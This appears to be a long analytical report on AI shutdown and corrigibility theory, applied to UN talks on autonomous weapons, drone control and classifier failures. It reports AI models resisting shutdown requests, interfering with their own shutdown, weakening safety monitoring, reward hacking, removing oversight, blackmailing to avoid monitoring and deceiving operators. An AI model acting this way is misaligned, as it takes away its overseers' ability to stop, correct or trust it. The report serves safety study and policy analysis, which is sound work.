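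The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to influence whether it is shut down. An agent is not much use if it can't put off a small gain for a larger one. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Thornley shows that, under mild assumptions, it would also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. The patience that makes an agent good at long tasks therefore also makes it willing to give up more to interfere with its shutdown button.

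Developers could try to train agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because an agent could create a decoy button, mislead its operators, or get another agent to block shutdown. Training against each method might teach the agent to avoid only those methods, and nobody can yet check whether it has learned the general rule.

Thorstad objects that the theorem linking preferences to interference describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog that prefers to eat something disgusting on the pavement may still drop it when told to. A request to stop gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be harmful. It also turns tampering into disobedience, and an agent that respects human preferences would not be indifferent to that. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing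 that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Defenders of the theorems can reply that people need the button when the agent doesn't respect their preferences enough. The request might then change nothing. Both sides have a point, because the theorems identify the conditions an agent has to violate to be safe but don't show how likely a real agent is to satisfy them all.

Thorstad also disputes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations unlike their training. For any learned goal that favours shutting down, they construct another that fits the training equally well but favours carrying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. If every goal that fits the training is equally likely, and there are many ways to carry on, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that the goals that fit the training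 are not equally likely, because agents generalise from what they have learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. Thornley calls the condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters before it shuts down. A POST-agent has preferences between trajectories that end at the same time, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

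People have incomplete preferences too. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No set of utility scores can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as two flavours with different scores.

Thornley tests the idea on an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. If the agent allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then has a 90% chance of shutting down early. If it doesn't shut down early, it runs for another step and makes two more. Resisting loses the first paperclip but cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. An ordinary agent resists because doing so makes 1.8 paperclips on average, compared with 1.2 for allowing shutdown.

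The POST-agent compares its options separately for each length of life. If shutdown comes early, allowing it gives one paperclip and resisting it gives none. If shutdown comes later, allowing it gives three and resisting it gives two. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, and the agent gives no weight to resistance making a longer life more likely. Thornley proves that such an agent won't resist when resisting leads to a worse result at each length of life. This holds even if people wouldn't approve of the agent's goal, which is a major advantage over the off-switch game.

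Critics point out that an agent with incomplete preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might complete its preferences to prevent this, which would remove the safety that incompleteness provided. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but for engineering purposes it only has to be possible to build an agent that does so.

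Reduced performance is a harder problem. Thorstad discusses tests that Carissa Cullen and colleagues ran in 2026 on small agents collecting coins in a grid. The agents learned to vary the length of the game at random, as they were trained to do, and scored close to the maximum for usefulness. But this score compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a game of the same length. In Thorstad's example, an agent can collect more coins by extending a game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent usually does so, while a POST-agent still chooses the short game some of the time, however many coins it could collect in the longer one.

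Thorstad compares the POST-agent to a tax dodger who reasons that not paying leaves them better off whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection: this reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one of the two outcomes, and a POST-agent has no preference about how long it runs. The agent is therefore consistent, but users still lose the coins. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make an agent that does what people want or that reliably avoids resisting shutdown. Some loss of performance may be acceptable for that purpose.

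### Putting obedience first

A more direct approach is to rank obedience above every task, so that no amount of success at a task can make up for ignoring an order to stop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a shutdown instruction this kind of priority, but only once someone has given the instruction. Evading it would then be infinitely worse than failing at any task.

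Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" safety target than the whole of human value. Nayebi's earlier *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five goals for an agent, placing deference to people and preserving their access to the off switch above honesty, limiting side effects and the task itself. The paper proves that an agent with this ranking is corrigible in an off-switch game where the human and the machine have different information. It also proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation over many steps when the agent has learned its goals with small errors. However, it proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility.

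Soares and colleagues warned against protecting shutdown "at all costs". An agent that did so might waste valuable resources checking again and again that people could still stop it. An agent that gives priority only to a shutdown order already issued avoids this waste, but it has no strong reason to keep the off switch working before an order comes. Nayebi therefore ranks access to the switch as a separate goal. Designers still have to decide how much checking is enough.

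### Keeping people able to decide

Carey and Everitt define corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. They formalise a version called shutdown instructability, which requires that the agent shuts down when asked, that it keeps the human well enough informed to ask when shutdown would be beneficial, and that shutting down does not itself cause harm.

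They distinguish this from shutdown alignment, under which the agent stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. If a drone's target turned out to be a school bus, a shutdown-aligned drone would break off the attack by itself, and its operator might never learn of the mistake. An instructable drone would make sure the operator knew about the bus in time, and would break off when told to. It would also have to stop safely, so cutting its engines over a crowded street would not qualify.

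The definition has the strength that nobody can call a system controllable just because it has a button, if the operator has no real chance of using that button well. One objection is that an excellent machine could fail the definition because of the person supervising it, since no machine can guarantee an attentive human. An operator may have all the necessary information and still be asleep, or be watching twenty other drones. Shutdown alignment requires less of the operator, but it relies on the machine to detect its own mistakes.

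### Would training produce such an agent?

These definitions mostly describe an agent that already has suitable preferences. Developers train preferences into modern systems and can't specify them directly, so a proof about an ideal agent may not apply to the trained system.

*The Veto Variable* argues that human override hinders an agent's pursuit of any goal the agent treats as settled. It conjectures that most agents will treat their goals this way, which would leave little room for the uncertainty that the off-switch game needs. It also presents the opposing view of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano argues that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable and self-correcting. No result has resolved the disagreement.

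*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, concludes that regulators should not depend on an agent's cooperation. It recommends permissions that limit what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it, and external controls that work whether or not the system complies. The paper goes somewhat too far in treating the theorems as proof that nobody can ensure shutdown from inside the agent, since they show only that certain kinds of agent fail. But its advice is sensible as long as developers can't check which kind they have built.

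The table lists what each definition requires of the machine and of the people responsible for it.

| Definition | What the machine must do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (the five requirements) | Stop on command, leave the button alone, build only agents that obey shutdown, and otherwise do its task | Decide when to press the button and specify what a safe shutdown is |
| Utility indifference | Treat a press and no press as equally good | Make sure that anything the machine builds can also be stopped |
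| Off-switch game | Serve the human's interests, remain unsure what they are, and treat a press as evidence | Judge the machine's plans well and make few mistakes |
| Safe interruptibility | Learn as if nobody will interrupt it again | Write a correct reward function and accept that some early interruptions will fail |
| POST | Have no preference between trajectories of different lengths | Make sure that resisting has a cost, and accept some loss of performance |
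| Obedience first | Rank an order to stop above any task | Give the order and decide how much checking is enough |
| Shutdown instructability | Obey, keep the human informed, and shut down without causing harm | Pay attention and ask for shutdown when it would help |

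## Is a weapon that cannot be terminated the same as an AI that resists shutdown?

Of all the Geneva criteria, the one describing a weapon that cannot be terminated comes closest to a concept in alignment research, that of an AI that resists shutdown. The diplomatic texts are mainly about whether a means of termination exists, while research on corrigibility mostly assumes there is a shutdown button and studies what the machine does about it.

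China defines an unacceptable weapon as one for which "there is no way to terminate the operation". Under the deactivation clause in the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 text, people should be able to deactivate a weapon, or the weapon should be able to disable itself. Neither text mentions obedience, and an engineer could check a weapon against either one by looking for a receiver, a stop code or a timer.

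China's definition probably covers a weapon that ignores every order to stop, because nobody can terminate it, but it doesn't cover one that usually obeys. In one set of tests by Biyani and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 failed to comply with 3.9% of genuine requests to stop. A weapon with that record could clearly be terminated, so it would not meet the definition, but a commander who recalled a hundred of them could expect about four to carry on.

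### Two machines that keep going

Suppose enemy jamming cuts a drone's only radio link while it is circling over a road. Its operator sees that the approaching vehicle is a bus and sends an abort order, which never arrives. The drone's software would have broken off the attack as soon as it received the order, but the operator no longer has a way to terminate it.

Now suppose an AI agent at a command post is assigning targets to a group of drones. It receives an order to stop over a good connection but carries on because it has nearly finished its list. The means of termination works, but the agent has not complied.

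The two failures could look the same to the person giving the order. Biyani and colleagues also tested their seven models without giving them any way to check who had sent a request. In 385 of the 502 cases of non-compliance (77%), the model continued its task without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who gets no reply cannot tell whether the link has failed or the system received the order and carried on, and a stronger transmitter would fix only a failed link.

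Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues describe it, also covers the means of termination: a corrigible system repairs a broken shutdown button or reports it. A drone built to that standard might climb to regain its signal when jamming began, while a drone that only followed orders would fly on and wait for them.

A machine can also learn to weaken the means of termination. Engineers might train a drone in a simulator where every abort order ends the flight without a reward. The drone could learn to approach from behind hills, where orders seldom get through, much as Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot learned to stay indoors. An inspector would find that the drone's receiver works, and nobody would see the drone disobey an order.

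*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* separates the two requirements. It argues for systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if their designers made mistakes elsewhere. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module. The deactivation clause could require such a module, but it doesn't address the incentives of the software around it.

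### Mines that had to disarm themselves

States required some weapons to become harmless by themselves long before AI shutdown became a concern. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

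The drifting mine falls outside China's proposed ban because it cannot learn, but the 1907 rule would prohibit it unless it disarmed itself in time. That rule applies whether or not a mine is indiscriminate or learns from its surroundings. China joined the convention in 1917, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, 1907).

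The convention is a precedent for the idea, but weaker evidence that the idea works. It binds a country only in wars where every belligerent is a party to it, and it allowed navies with older mines to convert them "as soon as possible". A legal article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that for such reasons the convention has never strictly applied in a war. The convention also leaves out modern influence mines, which respond to a passing ship without touching it. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines.

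The CCW's mine protocol, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), limits how many anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery may remain active. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

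Of 10,000 scattered mines, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves in the first month, but at most 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do fail to destroy themselves and depend on the backup mechanism, it can fail in no more than 1% of them.

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits, unless the army keeps them in a marked and fenced area that its personnel monitor, and clears them before leaving. Monitoring and clearance then replace the timer. The rule is looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible". France and Germany included a similar exception in their 2022 proposal on deactivating autonomous weapons.

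The protocol also covers weapons that resist being disarmed, such as mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tampers with it. It allows these devices in general but forbids fitting a self-deactivating mine with one that can still work after the mine has stopped working. A deminer might well describe such a mine as resisting shutdown, but its designer built in the resistance to hinder the enemy, and an engineer can find the device by taking a mine apart. Alignment researchers, by contrast, worry about resistance that no designer intended.

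### When is a timer enough?

A timer raises no question of compliance because nobody has to give an order. The battery in a mine runs down whatever the mine is doing, and nothing in the mine can detect this or respond to it. The same is true of a simple missile with a separate circuit that disarms its warhead after twenty minutes.

A more capable agent might defeat its timer, but only if it had a goal that more time would serve, understood its situation well enough to recognise the timer as an obstacle, and could affect or bypass it. The last condition is easy to meet if the timer is only a number in software that the agent can edit, but much harder if the timer is a sealed circuit with its own power supply. Engineers can therefore get most of the protection by keeping the timer out of the agent's reach.

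Soares and colleagues would not rely on this kind of limit for very capable systems. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil, when the sensible repair is to change the design. A smarter-than-human system might find a way past limits that its makers thought were solid, so Soares and colleagues would prefer a system with no incentive to look for one. An added limit is probably good enough for a drone with modest software. It is less reassuring for an agent that commands several drones, because the agent could pass its remaining targets to a drone whose timer had longer to run.

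A timer can also cause trouble even when it works correctly. In one request, Biyani and colleagues told the model that it had used 95% of its computing budget and must stop immediately. Kimi K3 responded that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the tests without a way to verify the sender, this request produced more non-compliance than any other, at 20.6% on one set of programming tasks and 31.1% on another.

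A loitering munition whose software learned to maximise hits might similarly accept a doubtful target in its final minute. The warhead would still disarm on time, but that minute would be the most dangerous of the flight. A rule that required only a timer would not protect the people below.

### Ten seconds to decide

A weapon that accepts every command over a reliable communications link may still act too fast for anyone to stop it. Singapore raised this problem when Ireland proposed that people should retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. According to the transcript published by the United Nations (2026), Singapore's delegate thought the wording implied constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy. The delegate gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, and said a person was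 unlikely to have "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully" in that time.

The time available is the distance divided by the speed. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second from 10 kilometres away arrives in 10 seconds. A loitering munition flying at 50 metres per second from 2 kilometres away arrives in 40 seconds. The table shows how far each travels in the five seconds a person might need to notice a mistake, decide what to do and press a button. It also includes an airliner at a typical cruising speed.

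| Approaching object | Speed | Distance | Time until arrival | Distance covered in five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 1,000 m/s | 10 km | 10 seconds | 5 km |
| Loitering munition | 50 m/s | 2 km | 40 seconds | 250 m |
| Airliner | 250 m/s | 10 km | 40 seconds | 1.25 km |

If the defending gun must open fire by the time the missile is 2 kilometres away, its crew has eight seconds. One five-second decision leaves three seconds to spare, but two in a row would take too long, and missiles may arrive in groups larger than two. Singapore is right that a person cannot supervise each shot in such an attack.

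But a crew mainly needs to stop an air-defence gun when it has targeted the wrong object, which is often slower than a missile. The airliner takes four times as long as the missile to cover 10 kilometres. The crew could also set a minimum speed in the target profile so that the gun would ignore airliners. Neither the extra time nor the minimum speed would protect a friendly fighter jet that came in fast.

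Norway reads the Irish wording as not requiring anyone to supervise each shot. An air-defence crew can apply its judgement before the attack, by choosing which part of the sky the gun covers and switching it off when friendly aircraft are due. If the gun fires at the wrong aircraft, the crew may be too late to save that one but can still switch the gun off before the next arrives. The ICRC told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not necessarily mean controlling the weapon directly.

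This kind of control suits naval guns better than drones over a town. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that armed forces have mostly used systems such as the Phalanx, an American naval gun, against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. In such places, a judgement made at activation is likely to remain valid.

A judgement that a building is a military target may no longer hold by the time of the strike. The ICRC (2026) warns that targets used by military personnel may return to purely civilian use before then. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific object the weapon selects, so a commander who has chosen only a category of target cannot fully carry out that duty when activating the weapon. Someone may have to reconsider the attack while the weapon is in the air.

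For a loitering munition, 40 seconds is usually long enough for an attentive operator to do this, and the hours of searching beforehand allow far more time. The operator could call off the dive until the munition was about 250 metres from the target, or somewhat farther away if the link were slow. Singapore's example is a good reason to treat air defence differently, but a weak one for dropping the requirement for weapons that fly slowly or search for a long time.

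The ICRC proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and excluding objects that are targets only because of how someone is using them. This would protect the building even if the operator had fallen asleep or lost the link and could not stop the attack late.

### Should a weapon stop when its link fails?

Engineers have to decide in advance what a drone will do if it loses contact with its operator. If it abandons its attack, an enemy can protect a whole area with a jammer. If it continues, the operator cannot call off a mistaken attack, which puts people near the target at risk. The drone could also circle, which drains its battery, or fly home, which gives up the mission.

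The war in Ukraine has pushed designers towards weapons that can finish an attack after losing their signal. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, struck bombers at Russian air bases with small drones launched from lorries. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. This was the SBU's account of its own success, and it does not show how well the software would have handled a mistake. The targets also suited this design unusually well, because a parked bomber is military by nature and easy to distinguish from a civilian vehicle.

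Ukrainian and Russian forces also fly drones that pilots control through a long optical fibre trailing behind the drone. Radio jamming cannot cut this link, so the pilot can normally steer away until the last moment, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. With other drones, the pilot chooses a target by radio, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it over the last stretch, where jamming or terrain often blocks the signal.

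By March 2026, armed forces had used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. A person still chooses the specific target of a semi-autonomous weapon, so a drone of this kind would probably fall outside the GGE's characterisation of an autonomous weapon, even though it may be impossible to call off in the last seconds of flight.

Nothing in these examples suggests that a drone resisted an order. Tracking software that keeps a tank in the centre of an image has no preference about whether the flight continues. If the drone strikes after its pilot has changed their mind, it does so because the order to stop did not arrive. Engineers can address that with better communication links, a shorter period of unsupervised flight, or a rule about what the drone may do alone.

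The 1907 convention offers a model for such a rule, because it set a time limit that began when control was lost. An army could allow a drone that loses its link to complete an attack on a target its pilot has already chosen, but forbid it to select a new one. It could also set a time after which the drone must disarm itself. The right limit would depend on the target and the surroundings, since an hour might be harmless in the open sea but far too long over a city.

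### Who sent the order?

An enemy who captures the stop channel can do more than one who jams it, since a single forged order might ground an entire swarm. A digital signature guards against forgery because only someone with the right secret key can produce a valid one.

Biyani and colleagues found that AI agents without such a check tend either to disregard genuine requests to stop or to obey false ones. In one set of programming tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 47.5% of genuine requests, but it never obeyed a false request hidden in its data in 32 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4.0% of genuine requests, but it usually obeyed the false ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model that did fairly well on both tests, with 6.7% non-compliance and five false stops.

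When the models could verify a signature, non-compliance with genuine requests fell to 11.7% for Qwen and from 23.0% to zero for Anthropic's Fable 5. The verification runs sent requests at more points in each task, so the comparison is not exact, but the differences are large. They suggest that some apparent resistance to shutdown is doubt about who is asking.

The models could have settled some of that doubt but did not. Of the non-compliant responses in the same set of tasks, 38.6% described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and few used the signature check. On a battlefield where many signals are forged, suspicion would often be correct, which makes this fault hard to train away. A weapon could refuse a real order because it was trying to obey only its own commander, even if it gave no weight to its own survival.

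Signatures also bring back the problem of the means of termination. If a strike destroys the command post that holds the only key, nobody can produce a valid order, so a drone cannot be recalled even if its radio works and its software would carry out such an order. An army can reduce this risk by giving the key to more units, but each extra copy increases the chance that the enemy captures one.

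### Today's weapons and general models

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) applies the alignment researchers' concern, which it calls the "stop button problem", to weapons. It criticizes the rolling text for overlooking that autonomous weapons may actively resist shutdown, and concludes that people can't reliably control them.

The paper identifies a real gap in the text, but its conclusion is too strong for the weapons armies have today. Sari expects autonomous weapons to be limited to a few narrow tasks for the foreseeable future, such as matching objects to a target profile, because a weapon carries far less computing power than a headquarters. Such software doesn't compare what happens if it stops with what happens if it continues.

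A weapon with narrow software could still reject an order to stop for a simpler reason: its designer defined threats too broadly. In the United Nations talks, Türkiye interpreted the September 2026 text as allowing autonomous self-protection. Such protection is uncontroversial against a missile, but if a designer extended it to hostile signals, the weapon might classify a genuine order to stop as an attack, especially if the order arrived over a damaged link.

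The evidence of non-compliance comes from general models. In some tests, language models have interfered with their own shutdown. Thorstad points out that in the most comprehensive of these studies, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the interference once the instructions asked for compliance, and that the task involved no significant harm. In a follow-up with three leading models, clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that, outside such tests, agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

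These results are good evidence that a general model can fail to comply even when the means of termination works, but weak evidence of how often a military system would do so, because a model's behaviour varies with the task. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, Qwen failed to comply 13 times as often on one set of programming tasks as on another. An army could not safely assume that either rate would hold for a model directing an attack.

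Militaries are more likely to adopt general models in a headquarters than inside a small drone. Many of these models would be decision-support systems, which only advise people, so a clause on deactivating weapons would not normally cover them. But if a model assigns targets to drones and nobody reviews its choices, it could count as a component of the weapon under the GGE's September text.

Suppose such a model receives an order to halt the operation but continues to assign targets. If the drones take orders only from the model, its failure to comply keeps the whole group flying, even though each drone has a receiver and would obey a stop order. If people can also send a signed stop order directly to the drones, and that order overrides the model's, the drones that receive it will break off regardless of what the model does.

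## Does a ban on learning beyond human expectations catch misaligned goals?

A stop order helps only if someone realises that the weapon is pursuing the wrong target. The "evolution" criterion in China's 2022 paper could address the problem earlier, because it describes weapons that learn by themselves and develop beyond human expectations. Alignment researchers also worry about systems that behave unexpectedly, but in many of their experiments the problem arises during training, so a machine that stops learning before it leaves the factory can still pursue the wrong goal.

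### Three things "evolution" could mean

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The most obvious sense of "evolution" is that a weapon keeps adjusting its weights in the field. For example, a drone might count every large explosion as a success and change its weights to make similar attacks more likely.

A weapon can also adapt while its weights stay fixed. A drone can record where it found tanks and search those places first the next day, using the same network. Language models adapt to their context, the text they are working from, and often do a task better after seeing a few examples of it. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this mathematically as an implicit weight update. The context affects the output as a change in the weights would, but an inspector comparing the stored weights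 before and after would find no difference. This kind of adaptation can also go wrong. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), feedback during use can lead a model to pursue a measure such as social media engagement at the expense of safety, for instance by writing more toxic posts.

Finally, a weapon might have a capability that nobody predicted. Engineers could train a swarm to avoid collisions and discover in its first battle that it can also herd vehicles into a narrow street. The swarm had this ability when it left the factory, but nobody had tested for it.

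China's definition doesn't mention weights, so it probably covers a drone that adapts through memory, provided the results exceed expectations. It is less likely to cover the herding swarm, because the new capability has to come from "interaction with the environment". That phrase more naturally describes a device that learns in use, though a delegate could argue that a simulator at the factory is an environment.

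Measure 7C in the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 text recommends against weapons that modify their own mission parameters. It names real-time machine learning only as one example, so it also applies to changes made through memory. The table compares the two rules.

| What happens | China's "evolution" | Measure 7C |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon adjusts its weights in the field | Covered if the results exceed expectations | Covered if mission parameters change significantly without human intervention |
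| The weapon adapts through memory or context, with fixed weights | Probably covered, on the same condition | Covered, on the same condition |
| An untested capability from the factory appears | Probably not covered | Not covered, unless the weapon uses it to change its mission parameters |

### The agent that ignored the coin

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations that differ from its training. Researchers had discussed the idea since at least 2016, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game.

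The player in CoinRun starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to a reward more likely. They generated many different levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route, but they always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

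They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. In training, moving right had earned the same reward as going to the coin and was apparently easier to learn. The agent had finished learning before they moved the coin, so a ban on learning after deployment would not have prevented the failure.

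An agent that ignores the coin can still pick it up by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava, so its score is poor evidence that it had learned to seek the coin.

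To find out what their agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The network's critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, so the critic had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part of the network that chose the agent's moves.

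Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. Under the first, the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the probability of the path is an average over the possible rewards:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × p(R)

Under the second, the system is a "device" that follows fixed rules without a goal, and p_device(τ) is the corresponding average over possible rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward but p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid, one system reliably went to the place where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. For a system that got stuck after its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, so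 it would be hard to run on a real weapon.

More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level.

But designers have to vary the right feature. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and was then offered a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and the designers could find out only by separating the two.

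### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Training a language model on a narrow task can cause much broader faults. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers in each subject. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice did not have this effect.

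The fine-tuning may partly bring out something already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, but suppressing that pattern throughout training reduced the rate to zero.

Developers rarely train models on bad advice deliberately, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. Earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. At OpenAI, a model in the o3-mini family learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It scored 0% on Wang and colleagues' main test for malicious or illegal suggestions, but in narrower tests it more often claimed to have answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety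 oversight to improve efficiency.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found broader effects. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also tested the model in other situations, including one in which it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs that never learned to.

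The effect varies across models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with two families of open models. The models readily learned to cheat when the prompt described the hacks, but GPT-OSS-120B showed little additional misbehaviour. When the models instead learned about the hacks from invented documents, one run of the small model Olmo 7B framed an innocent colleague in 65% of tests but gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions only 2.5% of the time.

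A model can also behave well or badly depending on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%, with no change to the weights.

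Removing bad examples from the training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on acceptable answers about choosing animals by sex, as farmers do when breeding them. The rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, while scores on general alignment tests hardly changed.

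The same kind of damage can affect reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), two reward models trained on narrow harmful data preferred harmful advice in 86.0% to 97.3% of comparisons on other subjects. Their scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 5.5 points, so a developer could easily miss the problem and pass it on to any model trained with them.

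This is more relevant to a language model that assigns targets at a headquarters than to the recognition software in a missile. An army could train such a model on a narrow task, then freeze its weights to comply with a ban on field learning. If training had given the model a tendency to deceive its operators, that tendency would remain after deployment.

### A classifier frozen at the factory

A much simpler system can have the same problem. A loitering munition might contain a classifier, a program that sorts images of vehicles into military and civilian. If its makers train it on photographs of army vehicles on the dirt tracks of a training ground and civilian vehicles on paved roads, it could learn to recognise the dirt. It might then label 95% of vehicles on dirt tracks as military, and 5% of those on paved roads, whether they are military or civilian.

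The makers test it on 500 military vehicles and 500 civilian ones, in the same surroundings as before. It recognises 475 of the military vehicles and mislabels 25 of the civilian ones, so it is right 95% of the time. The makers then freeze the weights, remove any ability to store new information, and deliver the weapon.

The army then sends it to a farming district where every road is a dirt track. Of the next 1,000 vehicles it detects, 20 are military and 980 belong to farmers. The classifier correctly labels 19 of the military vehicles but also labels 931 of the farmers' vehicles as military, so only 2% of the vehicles it would attack are military.

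This weapon has not evolved in China's sense, because it has learned nothing since it left the factory. It also complies with measure 7C, because it is searching for military vehicles in the area and during the hours its commander set, and it has changed none of those parameters. It would satisfy Türkiye's interpretation of paragraph 36D, recorded in the United Nations transcript, for the same reason.

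This classifier is hypothetical, but real ones have learned from backgrounds. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) studied MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. A network given the whole image identified 99.1% of the vehicles. Another network, trained and tested on images with the vehicle blanked out, identified 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

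That result shows the background is enough to identify many of the vehicles, but it doesn't prove that an ordinary network uses it. An earlier study, *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), found that networks rely on both the vehicle and the background. Shaya also tested the effect of changing the background, using a newer set of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network identified 96.8% of the vehicles correctly in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. When Shaya removed the background in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the network's errors.

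Naming one of 40 civilian models is harder than telling a tank from a tractor, so these figures do not predict how often a weapon would attack the wrong vehicle. They do show that an excellent test score can depend on where the images came from. An army could easily check for this as Shaya did, by removing the vehicle from a picture and testing whether the classifier still labels the picture "military vehicle".

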